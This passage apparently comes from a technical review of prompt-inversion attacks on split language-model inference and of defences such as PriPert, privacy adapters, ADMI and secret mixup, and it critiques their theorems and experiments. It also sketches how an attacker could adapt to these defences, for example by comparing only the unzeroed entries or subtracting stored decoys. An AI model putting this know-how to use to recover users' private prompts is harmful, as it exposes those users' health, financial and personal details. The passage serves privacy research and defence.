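With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ in the example, the newer limit implies a typical error of at least 0.21 in the estimated embedding. An error of that size is well inside the margin of 0.71, so rounding nearly always reduces it to zero. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) gives an earlier limit for split inference, but it covers only unbiased attacks, whose guesses average out to the true input. It therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who rounds to a known vocabulary.

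Hwang and colleagues also extend their limit to functions that add no noise but discard some directions. If the client layer multiplied the second number by 0 instead of 0.5, no attacker could work out that number from the activation. But the activations of the three words would still differ, at (2, 0), (0, 0) and (−2, 0), so an attacker who tests each word would identify "dog" with certainty. An attacker can therefore recover a token without recovering its embedding if the remaining directions distinguish it from the other tokens.

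### Fan and Wang's amplification factor

Fan and Wang start from the same approximation to explain why ActInv works so well. They want to know how strongly each layer amplifies a disturbance when an attacker works backwards through it, so they define the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF). A high PAF is supposed to mean that a layer resists reconstruction, and a low one that it leaks. It comes from a theorem which, with $s_i^2$ for the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$, states that

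$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert^2 \le \sum_i \left( \frac{\lVert \delta J^\top \rVert \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + 1}} \right)^2 .$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\delta J^\top$ and the input direction $p_i$. Fan and Wang then divide by the length of the disturbance, replace the sum of squares with a sum of absolute values for numerical stability, and average over random disturbances:

$$\mathrm{PAF} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)} \sum_i \left| \frac{\lVert J \rVert \cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + 1}} \right| ,$$

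where $\lVert J \rVert$ is the largest singular value.

They estimated the PAF of every layer in the first five blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, Falcon3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, using 100 prompts from AlpacaEval. In Falcon3-1B, it ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. The same type of layer could have very different scores in two models. For example, the normalisation layer in the first block scored 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Within one model, layers of the same type had similar scores in every block except the first.

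In all four models, the activation functions had low scores. An activation function is the nonlinear step inside a feed-forward network. Fan and Wang describe it as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They conclude that activation functions are weak points that help the attacker, contrary to the usual assumption that nonlinearity makes a model hard to invert.

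### Two errors in the theorem

The theorem's proof begins correctly. The closest match satisfies $\Delta z = \delta J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1}$, and the inverse matrix divides the part of $\delta J^\top$ along $p_i$ by $s_i^2$. The correct result is therefore

$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert^2 = \sum_i \left( \frac{\lVert \delta J^\top \rVert \cos\theta_i}{s_i^2} \right)^2 .$$

Fan and Wang have $s_i$ in the denominator where $s_i^2$ belongs. They then add 1 to each eigenvalue so that the formula also works when $JJ^\top$ has no inverse. Adding 1 makes the denominator larger, which shrinks the estimate, but they state in the proof that it makes the denominator smaller and so gives a safe upper limit.

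The three-word example shows that the theorem is false. A disturbance of −0.3 on the weak axis causes an input error of 0.6, or 0.36 when squared. In the theorem's formula, $\delta J^\top$ has length 0.15, so the upper limit on the squared error is $0.15^2 / 1.25 = 0.018$, a twentieth of the true value.

For a disturbance of length 1 along a single direction, the theorem limits the input error to $s/\sqrt{s^2 + 1}$, while the true error is $1/s$. This limit is always below 1, so if the theorem were correct, no layer could amplify a disturbance. The limit also rises with $s$, while the true error falls.

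This may be why Fan and Wang write that reconstruction is most sensitive to a disturbance along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, whereas in the standard analysis it is most sensitive along the direction with the smallest. Their own defence, PriPert, targets the directions to which the forward pass is least sensitive, which agrees with the standard analysis and contradicts their earlier statement.

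### Are activation functions weak points?

The PAF has the same errors as the theorem, and the largest singular value in its numerator also makes it rank some simple layers in the wrong order. If a layer divides a single number by ten, an attacker recovers the input by multiplying by ten, which also makes any disturbance ten times larger. The layer's PAF is $0.1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.1, which would mark it as very leaky. If a layer instead multiplies by ten, inverting it shrinks any disturbance to a tenth, but its PAF is higher, at about 1.

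A sigmoid is a shrinking layer of this kind. Its slope is at most 0.25, so an error in its output becomes at least four times larger at its input. At an input of 5, where the curve is nearly flat, a small error grows about 150-fold. The attacker works backwards from output to input, so flatness amplifies errors. Fan and Wang attribute the low scores to this flatness because a function with almost no slope suppresses any change, but that is true only of changes passing forwards from input to output. Qwen's activation function multiplies its input by the sigmoid, and the result also has flat stretches, so the same objection applies.

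The same objection applies to their advice for future work, which is to design activation functions that resist inversion. A designer who aimed for a high PAF might choose a steeper function, which would make the layer easier to invert.

The printed formula also contradicts Fan and Wang's statement that a layer which returns its input unchanged has a sensitivity of 1. For a single number, the formula gives 0.71. For a vector of 768 numbers, it gives about 15.6, because a sum of absolute values grows with the number of directions. The scores they report are mostly far lower than 15.6, so their program may have computed something else. We therefore can't infer exactly what is wrong with the measurements from the formula's flaws.

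ActInv can recover the input through five blocks even though their activation functions are hard to invert. A likely reason is that each attention or feed-forward layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This residual connection carries the original input forward unchanged, and the Jacobian of the whole step is $I + G$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $G$ is the Jacobian of the added output. If the largest singular value of $G$ is 0.3, every singular value of $I + G$ is at least 0.7, even if the layer contains flat activation functions that are impossible to invert on their own. Fan and Wang exclude residual connections from their analysis, so a score for an isolated layer is a poor measure of how hard the client layers are to invert together.

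### The bypass check

Fan and Wang also tested the PAF experimentally. They replaced one layer at a time with the identity, so that it returned its input unchanged, and ran ActInv on each altered model. They predicted that removing a layer with a high PAF would help the attack, because the layer would no longer amplify errors, and that removing one with a low PAF would make little difference. If so, the removed layer's PAF should correlate positively with the attack's ROUGE-L.

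The correlations they report are all negative:

| Model | Correlation between PAF and ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.81 |
| Falcon3-1B | −0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.68 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.59 |

If we take the numbers at face value, reconstruction was worse after a high-PAF layer was removed, which is the opposite of the prediction. Yet Fan and Wang write that the results match the prediction, and that reconstruction quality dropped when they removed low-PAF layers. The caption adds to the confusion because it gives the correlation as between 0 and 1.

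They may have correlated the PAF with the fall in ROUGE-L rather than with ROUGE-L itself. That would reverse the sign and match their description, but it doesn't match the caption.

Even with the right sign, the check would be weak evidence. ROUGE-L was already 0.96 for Qwen3-0.6B with every layer in place, so removing a layer could hardly improve it. Replacing a layer also changes the input to every later layer, which can make the attack easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the removed layer. Some layers output a longer vector than they receive, and Fan and Wang don't explain how they replaced those with the identity. Layers of the same type also score alike across blocks, so the check compares about ten types of layer rather than 50 independent cases.

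### What remains of the explanation

The singular values of the client layers as a whole and the distances between token embeddings explain why a disturbed activation can still lead to the right token, and why a moderate increase in noise can suddenly ruin the attack. The analysis doesn't need a score for each layer. Ten times the noise causes roughly ten times the input error, which has no effect on the recovered token while the error stays within the rounding margin but a large effect once the error exceeds it. Qwen3-0.6B fits this pattern, since ActInv's precision hardly changed up to noise 0.01 and collapsed between 0.1 and 1.

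Fan and Wang are also right that the same reasoning applies without a defence. ActInv stops after 2,000 steps with a small mismatch left, which acts like a small disturbance. Rounding removes the resulting error unless it lies along a very weak direction or the token has a close neighbour.

A deeper split probably creates weaker directions, because a direction that one block shrinks can shrink again in the next. This would explain why ActInv recovered less at deeper splits when the client set half of the entries to zero. But the analysis is less reliable for disturbances this large, because the matrix approximation holds only close to the true input and a search can also get stuck before it reaches the best match.

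None of these studies measured both the singular values of a language model's client layers and the gaps between its tokens, so this explanation of ActInv is plausible but untested. Testing it should take fairly little compute. For each prompt, one could add a known disturbance, use the Jacobian to calculate the expected input error, and predict whether rounding would still return the right token. Zhang and colleagues describe a way to calculate this error without storing the full Jacobian. If the predictions matched the tokens that ActInv gets wrong on both Qwen3-0.6B and Falcon3-1B, they would also explain why noise 1 defeats the attack on Qwen but not on Falcon.

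## Can a carefully aimed disturbance protect better than random noise?

Random noise spreads evenly over all directions, but an attacker who works backwards through the client layers amplifies it mainly in the directions that those layers shrink. A client that knew the weakest direction could put the whole disturbance there. For $N$ activation numbers and singular values $s_i$, this makes the attacker's input error larger than equally long random noise would, typically by a factor of

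$$\frac{1/s_{\min}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i 1/s_i^2}},$$

which lies between 1 and $\sqrt{N}$. In the three-word example, with singular values of 2 and 0.5, the factor is only 1.37. For a six-token prompt in GPT-2, it could reach 68 if one direction were far weaker than all the others. The client could then get the same protection from a much smaller disturbance, which should do less harm to the answer.

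Fan and Wang built their defence, PriPert, on this idea. They had first tried replacing the model's activation functions with the identity, but the model then only repeated meaningless characters.

### How PriPert chooses what to change

PriPert looks for the disturbance $\delta$ that causes the largest input error within a budget $\mu$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_q \le \mu.$$

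Here $z$ is the prompt's true token embeddings, and $\hat{z}$ is what an attacker gets by inverting the disturbed activations exactly. A subscript of 2 means ordinary length, and a subscript of 0 means the number of nonzero entries.

Fan and Wang describe PriPert as balancing two aims, misleading the attacker and preserving the answer, but its formula contains only the first aim and a limit on the disturbance. The formula doesn't include the server's blocks because the client has no access to them.

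To predict the attacker's error without running an attack, PriPert uses the inverse of the client layers' Jacobian, $J^{-1}$, which converts a small change in the activations into a change in the embeddings. This conversion varies along the way from the true activations $H$ to the disturbed ones, so the exact error is an integral. PriPert approximates it by averaging the two endpoints:

$$\hat{z} - z = \int_0^1 \delta\, J^{-1}(H + t\delta)\, dt \ \approx\ \delta\, \frac{J^{-1}(H) + J^{-1}(H + \delta)}{2}.$$

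Suppose the client layer takes the square root of a single number, so the attacker inverts it by squaring. A disturbance that moves the activation from 3 to 4 moves the attacker's estimate from 9 to 16, an error of 7. The slope of the squaring function is 6 at 3 and 8 at 4. Using only the starting slope would predict an error of 6, while using the average of the two slopes gives the actual error of 7.

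With half of the entries set to zero, the attacker's ROUGE-L was 0.52 with one point, 0.45 with two and 0.43 with three. Each extra point added about one second of client computation per thousand tokens, so Fan and Wang chose two.

The best disturbance depends on how the client measures the budget. If $q = 2$, the best disturbance lies along the weakest direction of the client layers and has length $\mu$. If $q = 0$, the budget limits how many entries the client may change. PriPert then scores every entry, leaves the highest-scoring entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

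Fan and Wang use the $q = 0$ version because it lowered the attacker's ROUGE-L by a further 0.05 to 0.1 at similar utility. They suggest that a small disturbance along one direction leaves the signs of most entries unchanged, and that the signs alone reveal something about the text. The $q = 2$ version may also protect less because it maximises the total error over the prompt. If the client computes one direction for the whole prompt, most of the disturbance could fall on a single token and leave the others readable. Zeroing entries also reduces the data to send.

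### Steps that are hard to reproduce

Each entry's score is the magnitude of the corresponding number in $\delta\,(J^{-1}(H) + J^{-1}(H+\delta))$. The client needs these scores to choose $\delta$, but computing them requires $\delta$. Fan and Wang don't say what value of $\delta$ the client starts from or whether it repeats the calculation.

They also don't explain how the client obtains $J^{-1}$. For six tokens in GPT-2, building $J$ exactly could take 4,608 gradient computations, followed by a matrix inversion. Yet they estimate that PriPert adds only three times the computation needed to run the client layers once. Their program must use some shortcut, and for details they refer to a textbook on numerical analysis.

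PriPert uses the score vector to select entries of the activations, although the vector describes errors in the embeddings. Embeddings and activations have the same number of entries, and residual connections preserve some correspondence between them, but this correspondence is loose after five blocks.

The selection rule also seems to be reversed. If a high score means that disturbing an entry misleads the attacker most, the client should set high-scoring entries to zero, but the published rule keeps them. This may be a misprint, or the program may compute a different score, so anyone rebuilding PriPert would have to try both versions of the rule.

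### PriPert and simpler defences at equal utility

Setting 70% of the entries to zero can be compared with adding noise of 0.1 only if both leave the model's answers equally good. The table therefore pairs settings whose answers to AlpacaEval's general questions received similar average grades from GPT-4o. Each cell gives ActInv's precision, then the average grade out of 4 and the setting.

| Model | PriPert | Sparsification by magnitude | Gaussian noise |
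|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.9% (3.11, ratio 0.3) | 99.7% (3.13, ratio 0.1) | 99.7% (3.14, noise 0.001) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.0% (2.63, ratio 0.7) | 99.4% (2.77, ratio 0.3) | 94.5% (2.64, noise 0.1) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.5% (2.34, ratio 0.9) | 92.9% (2.36, ratio 0.5) | Not tested |
| Falcon3-1B | 82.9% (2.28, ratio 0.3) | 95.6% (2.30, ratio 0.1) | 95.8% (2.15, noise 0.01) |
| Falcon3-1B | 32.6% (0.89, ratio 0.7) | 94.3% (0.89, ratio 0.5) | Not tested |
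| Falcon3-1B | 7.1% (0.48, ratio 0.9) | 34.4% (0.53, ratio 0.9) | 78.7% (0.53, noise 1) |

On Qwen3-0.6B, PriPert at a ratio of 0.7 and noise of 0.1 give almost the same average grade, but ActInv's precision is 18% against PriPert and 94.5% against noise.

The average slightly overstates PriPert's quality relative to noise, because PriPert's answers score higher for clarity and style but lower for content. Accuracy and completeness average 1.54 with PriPert at this ratio and 1.88 with noise. PriPert at a ratio of 0.5 is a fairer match for noise on content. It averages 1.91 on those two grades and leaves the attacker with 37% precision, which is still far better protection than noise gives.

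PriPert also beats the simpler defences on Falcon3-1B, but no tested setting both protects the prompt and keeps the answers good. At a ratio of 0.3, the answers are nearly as good as with the lightest noise, but the attacker gets 83% precision. At 0.7, precision falls to 33%, but the answers' average grade is 0.89, just below "poor" on the scale GPT-4o was given.

For Qwen3-30B, Fan and Wang report only two grades, accuracy and completeness, and give none under noise. The two grades average 2.73 for both PriPert at 0.5 and plain sparsification at 0.3, but precision is 47.8% with PriPert and 99.1% with plain sparsification.

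Medical questions are again harder to protect. On iCliniq with Qwen3-0.6B, PriPert at 0.5 and noise of 0.01 have about the same average grade, 2.17 and 2.15. PriPert cuts the attacker's precision from nearly 100% to 49%, but PriPert's completeness grade is only 0.85, compared with 1.57 under noise.

Three earlier attacks also do worse against PriPert. With half of the entries set to zero on Qwen3-8B, the mean of precision and recall is as follows:

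| Attack | Sparsification by magnitude (%) | PriPert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier of Luo and colleagues | 18.57 | 1.91 |
| TBS of Dong and colleagues | 81.97 | 44.92 |
| Penalty and checking of Qu and colleagues | 95.57 | 46.11 |

### Doubts about the utility scores

PriPert's answers are surprisingly good. Plain sparsification deletes the smallest entries, which changes the activation least for a given number of deletions. PriPert deletes a different set, so it changes the activation at least as much. Yet at a ratio of 0.9 on Qwen3-0.6B, its answers get an accuracy grade of 1.84, compared with 0.07 for plain sparsification. PriPert's objective doesn't explain this difference, because it doesn't include the server's blocks.

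Some of the reported grades also contradict each other. On Qwen3-0.6B at a ratio of 0.5, PriPert has an average grade of 2.92 in the main results but 2.36 in the test of the two-point approximation, although its ROUGE-L is 0.45 in both. Plain sparsification also scored 2.36 at this ratio. If 2.36 is PriPert's true grade, its answers are no better than those of plain sparsification, although the attacker still recovers far less.

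In the printed example, the answer to the prompt about horror movies and roller coasters is word for word the same under PriPert at 0.9 as under plain sparsification at 0.7. Two different disturbances could produce the same short answer, but a copying error seems at least as likely. An independent replication should therefore measure utility as carefully as recovery.

### The cost to the client

PriPert takes 4.37 seconds per thousand tokens on an RTX 4090, compared with about one second for noise or plain sparsification. A phone would take longer in all three cases.

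Fan and Wang propose applying PriPert only to sensitive tokens. On iCliniq, GPT-5 marked 19% of tokens as medical terms and 4% as private information. Protecting only the medical terms took 1.64 seconds per thousand tokens, and protecting only the private information took 1.16.

A real client couldn't send its prompt to GPT-5 for labelling without revealing it, so it would need its own labelling model, and those times don't include running one. There is also no reported result for how much an attacker recovers when PriPert protects only some tokens. The activations of later tokens carry traces of a protected token, and the readable words around it would help a language model guess it.

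### Does PriPert guarantee an error?

Fan and Wang support PriPert with a theorem that sets a minimum for the attacker's input error:

$$\lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert \ge \frac{\mu}{C},$$

where $C$ is the most that the client layers stretch a small change anywhere between $z$ and $\hat{z}$. The reasoning is that the layers turn an input error into an activation error at most $C$ times as long, so an activation error of length $\mu$ requires an input error of at least $\mu/C$.

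This works only if the disturbance uses the whole budget, but the proof assumes only that its length is at most $\mu$. A disturbance of zero meets that condition and causes no error.

The bound also assumes that the attacker inverts the disturbed activations exactly. Fan and Wang write that it is "independent of the adversary's reconstruction strategy", but an attacker who tests tokens and picks the right one has an input error of zero. The bound doesn't cover this attack because the right token doesn't reproduce the disturbed activations.

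Even where the bound holds, it gives no reason to prefer PriPert to random noise, because it depends only on the length of the disturbance. In the three-word example, $C = 2$, so the bound for any disturbance of length 0.55 is 0.275. The error is exactly 0.275 when the disturbance is along the strong axis and 1.1 when it is along the weak axis. The theorem also doesn't cover the tested version of PriPert, which limits the number of changed entries, because the proof relies on properties of lengths that a count doesn't have.

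According to the theorem's second part, if $\mu$ is more than $C$ times half the distance from the true token to its nearest neighbour, picking the nearest token can't recover the true one. A counterexample has two tokens, at 0 and 1, and a client layer that returns its input unchanged, so $C = 1$. The client sends the token at 0 with a disturbance of −0.6, whose magnitude is above the threshold of 0.5. The attacker's estimate is −0.6, which is 0.6 from the true token and 1.6 from the other, so the attacker still picks the right one.

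The mistake is a reversed inequality. The triangle inequality implies that the estimate is at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from the wrong token, but the proof uses 0.4 as an upper bound on that distance.

This example also shows a weakness in PriPert's objective. Disturbances of −0.6 and 0.6 cause equally large errors, so they score the same under that objective, but only 0.6 hides the token. A better objective would push the estimate towards a particular wrong token instead of as far as possible in any direction.

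### An attacker who knows the selection rule

The evidence for PriPert's protection is therefore experimental, and all of the reported attacks may have treated the zeroed entries as real values. Cosine distance does not ignore zeros, as the masked comparison showed for plain sparsification, although Fan and Wang argue that it does and that ActInv therefore already adapts to the defence.

The difference matters more for PriPert. Plain sparsification deletes only small entries, so the zeros an attacker tries to match are close to the true values. PriPert can delete large entries, and matching those zeros moves the attacker away from the true text. This effect may explain some of PriPert's advantage over plain sparsification, and it would disappear if the attacker compared only the entries that the client sent.

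PriPert doesn't alter the entries it keeps, so an attacker with the exact client weights could check candidate tokens against those entries, as with plain sparsification. The pattern of zeros depends on the text, so the attacker could also apply the selection rule to a complete guess and check whether it deletes the same entries.

The attack by Qu and colleagues already checks candidates, yet it fell to 46%. Fan and Wang don't say whether the attack left the zeroed entries out of the comparison. Rerunning it without those entries would be an easy test.

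### Learning what to leave out

Another option is to train the client to send activations from which an attacker can't read the tokens. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) does this with small networks called privacy adapters. The client runs the first four layers, and an adapter after each layer compresses every activation to $r$ numbers, then expands it back to full length.

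The aim is to reduce the mutual information between the prompt $x$ and the activations $A$:

$$I(A; x) = H(x) - H(x \mid A).$$

$H(x)$ is the uncertainty about the prompt in bits, and $H(x \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the activations. If the mutual information is zero, the activations contain no information about the prompt.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly for a language model, so Noorbakhsh and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict each token from its protected activation. They train the adapters to make this classifier fail while the server's unchanged layers still predict the next word well. The classifier takes three training steps for each adapter step. A weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much privacy counts relative to prediction.

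An adapter's output replaces the activation instead of being added to it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove that if a client adds a deterministic change to the activations and different activations remain different, the mutual information stays the same. In their experiments, adapters that added their output reduced the accuracy of the classifier they were trained against to about 50%, but a new classifier trained on the finished defence recovered more than 85% of the tokens.

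The table shows results for the replacing adapters with $r = 256$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The classifier is newly trained, and the matching attack is a version of the one by Qu and colleagues. Each cell gives the value without the defence, then with it.

| Model and text | Classifier, tokens (%) | Matching attack, tokens (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, airline reviews | 92.4 → 63.4 | 89.5 → 47.4 | 33.7 → 90.1 |
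| Llama-2-7B, medical | 88.7 → 53.7 | 85.8 → 47.5 | 25.9 → 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, legal | 96.7 → 53.8 | 94.0 → 46.0 | 7.8 → 11.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, medical | 97.3 → 41.4 | 95.1 → 36.2 | 25.1 → 40.0 |
| Mistral-7B, medical | 87.1 → 60.8 | 84.6 → 56.4 | 29.4 → 30.1 |

The adapters prevent between a third and a half of the recovery in most of these cases. Their effect on perplexity ranges from almost no increase to nearly tripling it. With a small Jetson computer as the client, they add 5.6% to 8.4% to the total response time.

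On legal text, the adapters clearly protect better than noise at similar utility. Gaussian noise of 0.1 at every client layer gives a perplexity of 12.3 and leaves 89.4% of tokens readable, compared with 11.9 and 53.8% for the adapters. Noorbakhsh and colleagues report 51.2% for the adapters in their comparison of defences and attribute it to a new classifier, but their main results list that number for the classifier used in training. The same substitution makes the adapters look almost 13 points better on airline reviews.

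They also report that the adapters protect sensitive words more than common ones. "Sensitive" covers everything except the 118 most frequent function words and punctuation marks, so even "excellent" counts. At $\lambda = 0.9$, they report recovery rates of 54% to 58% for sensitive tokens and 88% to 99% for common ones. These figures can't come from the same runs as their main results, where overall recovery for this model and setting is 23% to 45%, because an overall rate must lie between the rates for the two groups.

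### Does the bottleneck remove the information?

Compressing a vector to 256 numbers need not remove information about the text. Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that it must, because many full-length vectors map to the same 256 numbers, but texts produce only a finite number of vectors, and 256 numbers are enough to keep them all distinct. At 16 bits each, these numbers can hold 4,096 bits, while identifying one of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens takes fewer than 15. The formal limit they derive from $r$ is therefore far above 100% recovery at every size they tested.

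Their results don't depend consistently on $r$ either. For Mistral on medical text, the new classifier recovered 60.8% of tokens at $r = 256$ but only 52.6% at $r = 1{,}024$, where perplexity was also slightly better. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference may be due to chance.

Most of the protection probably comes from training against the classifier, which looks at one position at a time. To justify treating positions separately, Noorbakhsh and colleagues claim that the information about a whole prompt can't exceed the sum of the information about each of its tokens. Their proof reverses an inequality, and the claim is false. Suppose the prompt is two independent random bits and the client sends only whether they are equal. This reveals nothing about either bit alone, but an attacker who knows the first bit can work out the second.

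Left-to-right attacks use this kind of information, since they test each token given the ones already recovered. Noorbakhsh and colleagues describe a matching attack that searches for embeddings and then converts them to tokens. They don't mention the left-to-right check that Qu and colleagues use, but their threat model gives the attacker the adapters' weights, so an attacker could run every candidate through the client layers and the adapters and compare the output with what the client sent. Politis and Pappas found that training a compressor to defeat classifiers gave no protection against an attack that included the compressor in its search.

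### Learning where to add noise

Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, combine training with randomness. In their U-shaped split, the client keeps the first four and last four layers, so the server doesn't see the answer directly. The server can still estimate it by feeding its own output into the public version of the last layers, because fine-tuning usually changes those layers only slightly.

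Their attack, PIDI, recovers both the prompt and the answer. It uses this estimate as a first draft of the answer and drafts the prompt with a small network trained on 50 examples. Activation matching then refines the draft in patches of 50 tokens, from left to right, and finally refines the whole draft at once.

Their defence, ADMI, has a part for each text. To protect the prompt, a small network turns each activation into a list of means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, draws a random number from each of these normal distributions, and converts the draws back into an activation. During training, the client pays a penalty of

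$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right)$$

for each activation. The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in which case the draws carry no information about the text. The model therefore learns to send a clear signal only where it improves the answer, and to send noise everywhere else.

To protect the answer, training makes the client's last layers differ from their public version. An adapter on the client's device also passes information from the first layers directly to the last ones, which helps repair the answer without sending anything more to the server.

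The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on questions about company finances. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many short word sequences the reconstruction shares with the original. METEOR measures how closely the model's answer matches a reference answer.

| Defence | Prompt recovered (BLEU) | Answer recovered (BLEU) | Answer quality (METEOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.891 | 0.560 |
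| Noise (DP-Forward) | 0.662 | 0.780 | 0.549 |
| Sparsification | 0.471 | 0.763 | 0.554 |
| Learned noise alone | 0.026 | 0.308 | 0.510 |
| ADMI | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.516 |

The learned noise accounts for nearly all of the prompt's protection, and the rest of ADMI mainly protects the answer. Across three models and three sets of questions, ADMI reduced prompt recovery from at least 0.84 to at most 0.051. It protected the answers less reliably. On general questions to Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker still recovered the answer with a BLEU of 0.489.

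Gu and colleagues' sparsification result differs sharply from Fan and Wang's. Gu and colleagues set at least 90% of the activation entries to zero and lost almost no answer quality, probably because fine-tuning lets the server's layers adapt to sparse activations. Tests on a model trained without the defence may therefore underestimate the utility of a retrained model.

ADMI requires fine-tuning, which took 27% to 57% longer with the defence than without it. ADMI also slows generation by 18% on Qwen2.5-7B and 25% on Llama-3-8B.

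Gu and colleagues tested ADMI against PIDI, BiSR and the attack that completes the answer with the public last layers. In all three attacks, the attacker has the original public model and the server's fine-tuned layers, but not the client's fine-tuned layers or the network that adds the noise. Activation matching therefore uses the public version of the client layers instead of the fine-tuned layers that produced the activations. A company that fine-tunes a model privately might keep the client's weights secret, but a vendor that ships the client layers already has them.

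The low scores thus reflect both the noise and the secrecy of the weights. Giving PIDI the defended layers would separate the two effects. The training penalty could also help, because its average is an upper limit on the mutual information, even for an attacker who knows every weight. Gu and colleagues report the attacks' success rates but not the value of this limit. The limit would have to be well below the roughly 17 bits that identify a token in these models to rule out recovery of most tokens.

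## How should a claim that a defence works be tested?

PriPert, the privacy adapters and ADMI all look strong in the experiments that introduced them, but those experiments used different scores, texts and attackers. Changing any one of these can change how strong the same defence looks.

### One defence, several verdicts

Secret mixup is a defence for split training that Politis and Pappas tested on GPT-2. Before sending an activation, the client blends it with a decoy $d_j$, a real activation from an earlier batch of its training text:

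$$\tilde{h}_j = 0.75\,h_j + 0.25\,d_j.$$

The client keeps its choice of decoy secret. The server returns the gradient for the blend, not for the real input alone. To correct for this, the client computes the decoy's gradient in a separate pass, subtracts a quarter of it from the returned gradient and divides the result by 0.75. This correction would be exact only if the server's layers were linear.

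The first four rows of the table are for the attack that uses activations alone, with public weights and 32 candidates per position. The ranges in the last two rows cover six attacks, both split depths, and both sets of weights.

| Score | No defence (%) | Secret mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, split after layer 3 | 97.4 | 90.0 |
| Tokens, split after layer 6 | 94.2 | 86.4 |
| Exact documents, split after layer 3 | 43.13 | 0.31 |
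| Exact documents, split after layer 6 | 13.71 | 0.04 |
| Names recovered in full | 67.36–97.44 | 47.85–66.15 |
| Numbers recovered in full | 97.64–100 | 93.94–96.50 |

Against secret mixup, the attacks recovered between 83% and 91% of tokens, about half to two thirds of names, and nearly all numbers, so the defence would hardly hinder an attacker looking for a phone number or a dose. Counting only exactly recovered documents would make it look almost perfect, since no attack recovered more than 1.48% of the 32-token documents exactly. The defence also raises the client's perplexity by 32% at layer three and 27% at layer six.

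The attack still recovers most tokens because the blend stays close to the true activation. If the decoy is as long as the true activation and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the blend and the true activation is still 0.95. If token errors were independent, 86.4% token recovery would give exact recovery of about 0.9% of documents, over 20 times the observed share. One position may therefore have failed in nearly every document. The first token is a likely candidate, since it was already wrong in almost half of the reconstructions without a defence.

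Exact-document recovery can also fall when a defence hides nothing. Politis and Pappas tested replica median, a defence against tampering that sends the same unaltered activations to three copies of the server's layers and takes the median of their outputs. Token recovery changed by less than one percentage point, but SipIt's exact recovery at layer three fell from 43.77% to 36.11%. The defended model came from a separate training run, so its client layers differed slightly, and small differences per token add up over a document. A drop of several points in exact recovery may therefore not mean that a defence protects the input.

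The attacks on secret mixup did not account for the decoys, so 83% to 91% is a minimum. A server that stores all traffic from a training run already has a blended copy of each activation that later serves as a decoy. It could try subtracting those copies from new messages, but nobody has reported testing this.

### The same attack on different texts

*LLM-Attack Suite* compares three kinds of text by running its simple linear attack on an undefended GPT-2 split after the sixth layer. The baseline is to always guess the most common token in the attacker's sample text.

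| Text | Attack (%) | Guess (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python source code | 64.94 | 20.31 | 44.63 |
| Clinical notes written from templates | 100.00 | 6.25 | 93.75 |
| Wikipedia (WikiText-2) | 63.25 | 2.64 | 60.61 |

The attack recovers source code and Wikipedia text about equally well, but its gain over guessing is 16 points smaller on code. Source code repeats a few tokens so often that guessing alone gets a fifth of the code right.

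The perfect score on clinical notes is weak evidence about real medical records, because these notes were made from templates that repeat the same phrases. The attacker's sample text therefore contains much of what the attacker needs to recover. The guesser scores exactly one token in 16 on both samples of these notes, a regularity that real notes wouldn't have.

The choice of text matters even more once the client adds noise. *LLM-Attack Suite* also contains tests of the same attack on other passages, with and without Gaussian noise of standard deviation 15. These are the results for inference:

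| Text | Tokens per passage | No defence (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 64 | 79.70 | 26.27 |
| Code | 128 | 86.71 | 32.92 |
| Wikipedia | 64 | 82.50 | 20.82 |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 90.22 | 26.17 |
| Dialogue | 32 | 76.99 | 55.05 |

Dialogue leaks least without a defence but most with noise, by more than 20 points. This noise prevents three quarters of the recovery on the 64-token Wikipedia passages but less than a third on dialogue, so testing only on those passages would overstate how well it protects dialogue. Some of the difference may come from short, common words that are easy to guess, but the table doesn't include the guessing rates needed to check this. By contrast, noise of 0.1 changed average recovery on code, clinical notes and Wikipedia by at most 1.4 points.

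### Personal details in prompts

Wikipedia passages contain few of the details that users most want to hide. In *PANOPTICON*, Thornton, Pritom and Gupta (2026) therefore had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 67,718 prompts on behalf of 9,674 invented people, one per person in each of seven categories. Six categories, including health, finance and government paperwork, call for personal details, and the seventh covers harmless requests such as recipes. Each prompt is labelled with the details it contains, so a study can score the recovery of those details separately.

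Thornton and colleagues then tried a simplified version of the attack by Qu and colleagues on activations from the model's last block. On 500 prompts, it recovered 0.93% of tokens and had an F1 score of 2.42% on personal details. With an extra refinement step, it recovered 2.11% of tokens on 50 prompts and had an F1 score of 0.44% on personal details. The full attack had recovered 88% of tokens from airline reviews.

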